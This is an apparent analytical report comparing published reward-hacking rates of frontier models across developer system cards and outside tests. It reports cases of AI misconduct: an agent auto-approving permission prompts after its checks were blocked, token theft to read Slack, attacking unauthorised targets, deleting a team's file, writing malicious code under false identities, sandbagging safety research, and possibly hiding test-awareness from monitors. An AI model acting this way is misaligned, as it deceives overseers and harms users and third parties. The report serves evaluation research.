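A model can also affect outsiders who have never used it, as happened to Hugging Face. Since the July incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers all use with tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its strongest models as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

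## What rates are reported for released models

Released models still exploit their graders, at published rates from under 0.01% to more than 60%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models. Much of the rest comes from what the testers counted and how strongly their tests encouraged exploits.

### Completions, tasks and temptations

Developers who monitor everyday use often count completions, and an agent can produce hundreds of these single responses in one task. If each completion has a probability p of containing an exploit, independently of the others, the probability of at least one exploit in n completions is:

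```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For p = 0.01% and n = 200 this comes to 2.0%, or about one task in fifty.

Real exploits tend to cluster, though. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview mostly tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access it needed for a task, or when a bug or outage blocked it. One such task may produce many attempts while thousands of others produce none. If every affected task contained ten completions with such attempts, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean only 0.2% of tasks were affected.

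Other testers build scenarios that invite reward hacking, for instance by making a task impossible or leaving an answer key where the model can read it. The resulting rate measures how often the model exploits such opportunities. Like a rate from training tasks full of loopholes, it is likely to be far higher than the rate in ordinary work.

The reported cheating rate depends on the denominator, even within one experiment. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of passing runs. A developer who wants to know how far a test score overstates a model's ability needs the rate among passing runs.

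### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the same upper bound reported for Mythos Preview. Because both figures are upper bounds, they don't show which model did this less often. They also exclude any cases the automated search missed.

Anthropic reported the same upper limit for how often Mythos Preview started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. In one case, an earlier version tried to switch off permission checks and was blocked. It then started a second agent with normal permissions and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent requested permission.

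The rates for training and internal use come from the same card, but they can't be used to tell whether Mythos Preview behaved worse in training than afterwards, because the training rate counts episodes and the internal-use rate counts completions. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic's tools flagged the model for escalating its access in about 0.2% of episodes, for instance by reaching a command line when the task restricted it to a graphical interface. That looks at least 20 times higher than the rate in internal use. But if episodes averaged 200 completions, and each flagged episode contained one escalation, the training rate would be 0.001% per completion, a tenth of the ceiling for internal use.

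Anthropic also tests finished models on tasks that have no honest solution. In one test, the model gets impossible coding problems, along with tools like those in Claude Code, the company's coding product. Mythos Preview hacked less often than every earlier Claude model, with or without an instruction that discouraged hacking, though Anthropic describes the improvement as slight.

The improvement was larger in a similar test where the model worked through a screen. The user might ask it to forward an email that does not exist. The model should tell the user the email is missing, but some models write one and forward it. When asked to tag a missing entry in a project's bug list, Mythos Preview sometimes created the entry first. Prompts that discouraged this behavior worked better on Mythos Preview than on the two older models in the comparison.

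### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the largest published comparison of two released models on the same work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one. Another model simulated the results of any tools they called. A monitor rated each new turn for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4.

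A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the action and would strongly object to it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 ratings of 3 (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a 4. Astra's count is 53% lower, but with numbers this small the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent.

These rates are per final turn, and a long task has many turns. The earlier turns came from a mixture of models, so the simulation also leaves out any problems Astra would have created for itself in those turns.

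Few of the serious cases OpenAI describes involve exploiting a grader. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Reward hacking appears among the milder flags, those rated 1 or 2, but OpenAI reports that it became less common while searching for credentials became more common.

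OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke misconduct. The one closest to reward hacking used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
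|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Unintended harm in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Working round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Unintended harm in office software, with the default rules on asking the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| Milder flags in replayed coding work | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |

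A result of 0% is weaker evidence when it comes from fewer runs. Zero attacks in 300 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. The rates also change when OpenAI revises a test. On a slightly updated version of the planted-flag exercises, Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs and got the flag in 53.0%.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its own flag-finding exercises. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action that aims at a shortcut and is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An automated monitor read each run, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software for leaks.

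The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for several of these models, each over 475 runs. They range from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and more if runs on the same exercise tend to have the same outcome, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank.

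AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases. Asking the models about their conduct did not make up for this, because they did not reliably admit to cheating. They also described it as wrong less than half of the time. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. It infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal, as one would expect if developers can train models to cheat less.

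Models rank differently on different tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, using a standard setup in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated this way. METR's report does not include the rate. In AISI's exercises, Sol ranked between two older OpenAI models. In one of METR's cases, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

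There was enough cheating to spoil the measurement that METR had set out to make. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the test at over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how one scores the runs with cheating:

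- As failures, which is METR's usual practice, they give 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The last interval is so wide because METR detected cheating in every attempt at several of the long tasks, so leaving out those runs left no data for these tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that models exploit their graders more when honest success is hard. It also means that an average over all tasks would understate how often models cheat on long ones.

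METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Kouremetis tested whether an instruction could stop the cheating. A plain request to solve the tasks legitimately was not enough. The study's measure of how often models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The models also moved from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. The study's 1,518 runs covered 23 tasks, three prompts and 22 models, with one run for each combination, so the results for individual models are much less certain than the averages.

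### The Gray Swan tracker

The newest models appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This definition of reward hacking is broader than special-casing a test, because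 it includes cheating that doesn't fool a grader.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The table below compares the tracker's results with those of the other tests. Its figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Date (2026) | Test | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
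| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | Getting round restrictions in internal use | Completion | under 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Serious flags in replayed coding work | Final turn of a task | 0.063% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July | UK flag-finding exercises | Run | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | UK flag-finding exercises | Run | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | UK flag-finding exercises | Run | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | July | UK flag-finding exercises | Run | 14.1% |
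| 22 models, average | July | Dreadnode's cybersecurity tasks | Passing run | 37.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Gray Swan tracker | Run, mean of 25 scenarios | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 8.0% |
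| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | December | Gray Swan tracker | Same | 62.8% |

Differences as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% cannot be noise, but small ones may be. If each scenario had only five runs, a model's average could change only in steps of 0.8 points. Scores such as 1.1% and 4.1% fall between those steps, so at least some scenarios must have had several variants, but the sample is still modest. An average of 0.8% could also come from a model that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario would see the model cheat far more often than the average suggests.

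Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer tells a user little about how a particular model will behave.

Models with low scores here have far higher rates on other tests. On the honeypot that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, about eight times its rate in the tracker. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the tracker's best model, won 19 of Hoang's first 20 chess games and drew the other. In all 20, it used a chess program, which the prompt had not explicitly ruled out. After Hoang defined "your own ability", it played without the program and lost. A model with a low average rate can still cheat almost every time in a particular situation, especially one where the rule is open to interpretation and honest play is unlikely to succeed.

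### The dispute over Astra's alignment

When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI called it "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Critics doubt that the tests can support this claim.

OpenAI bases its case partly on how it built the tests. It made several after Astra's training had finished, including the one with warnings and access errors. It developed the planted-flag exercises after the Hugging Face incident, but did not create training tasks to match them. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If those penalties are why Astra left the planted flag alone, their effect carried over to a situation it had not met before.

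The critics' main objection is that Astra may have recognised the tests. In the replayed coding work, its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI responds that it excluded every task where either model mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only the suspicions that the models wrote down, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning. When told to write its reasoning in a particular style, such as alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length.

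OpenAI concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write anything incriminating. The monitor in the replay judged the models by their reasoning, so it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct. If, hypothetically, it caught 90% of Sol's serious actions, it would have to have caught only about 42% of Astra's to explain the whole difference between the models.

Some critics find zero attacks on the planted flag more worrying than a few would have been, because a model that had only learned to avoid getting caught would give up the most obvious violations first. METR had raised this possibility in June, when it said that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior had somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse.

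Taken too far, this argument would count every possible result against the developer. In a more careful version, a moderate fall across many tests counts in the developer's favor, while a sudden fall to zero in the most conspicuous test is ambiguous. By that standard, the 53% reduction in the replay is evidence in OpenAI's favor, and the planted-flag result adds little evidence either way.

The critics also point out that the improvement is greatest in tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident and smaller in ordinary work, which could mean that OpenAI trained away particular faults but left the general tendency in place. The reductions in the table above broadly fit this pattern, but they would also do so if OpenAI had picked its tests with Sol's failures in mind. The hardest ExploitGym tasks were central to an incident in which Sol took part, so almost any other model might do better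 than Sol on them.

GPT-6 Sol provides some evidence against the idea that Astra is only hiding its misconduct. OpenAI released this cheaper model later in September, after training it with the same types of data and methods. It controls its written reasoning much less well than Astra (23.2% on the measure above) and mentions tests about half as often, but it did not attack the planted flag either. In its own replay of 50,319 tasks, it received 42 serious flags to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66, or 36% fewer. If good results depended on concealment, GPT-6 Sol should have done visibly worse than Astra on the planted flag. It could still have recognised the exercise without writing so, but the simplest explanation is that the new training reduced this kind of misconduct.

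It is unclear how far the improvement extends. The UK institute put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked outside targets. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created false identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra sometimes noticed flaws in the simulation, so it may have believed that nobody could be harmed. The institute could not yet tell how much such a belief affected its behavior.

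This result is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to take shortcuts. As in the chess games, Astra mostly respected stated limits but was much less reliable about limits it had to infer. Reward hacking often violates unstated limits, because few people who ask for a fix to a leap-year bug think to forbid a special case for February 2024.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote about being evaluated in half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

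### Worse work on safety research

In November, OpenAI reported a fault in Astra that the September tests had not revealed. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research into making models more capable. It did not tell the user that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Before the release, the UK institute had looked for sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none.

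Doing worse on purpose is the opposite of chasing a high score, so this is not reward hacking. It is still relevant to comparing early and late versions, because the gap grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI could not identify. An earlier checkpoint would therefore have been more trustworthy in this respect than the released model. OpenAI's monitors also missed most of the behaviour. An action such as stealing a token leaves evidence in the record, whereas a half-hearted attempt at a hard problem looks much like an honest failure. The low flag counts in the replay are therefore better evidence about actions like token theft than about deliberate underperformance.

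### Which system cards allow a comparison with earlier versions

Measuring what changed before release requires results from the same exploit test, in the same unit, for a checkpoint from before alignment training and for the released model. The system cards provide parts of this comparison.

The card for Mythos Preview gives the most detail on earlier versions, but it often gives descriptions or upper limits instead of rates that can be compared with the final model's. Anthropic ran its public auditing tool, Petri, on a version "significantly earlier" than the final one, and expected the final model to do better. Andon Labs, an outside tester, put an earlier version in charge of a simulated vending business and found it more aggressive than older Claude models. The card also compares the base model with the final one on the same transcripts, but this shows only the combined effect of all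 the training after pretraining.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports the rate of rewarded cheating on training tasks throughout reinforcement learning, which lets readers compare the start of the run with the end. The released model's rate in internal use is given in a different unit, so it can't be compared directly with the training rates.

The Astra card also tracks changes during training, but in the model's reasoning. OpenAI measured how often Astra behaved well in a test apparently because it had been thinking about oversight. It cautions that the length of the reasoning and the share of good behaviour also changed during training. It also found that Astra reasoned slightly more about grading and monitoring as training went on, though the increase varied by task. The card shows that Astra exploits less than GPT-5.6 Sol in several tests, but because neither reasoning measure counts exploits,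 it doesn't show whether Astra exploits less than its own earlier checkpoints.
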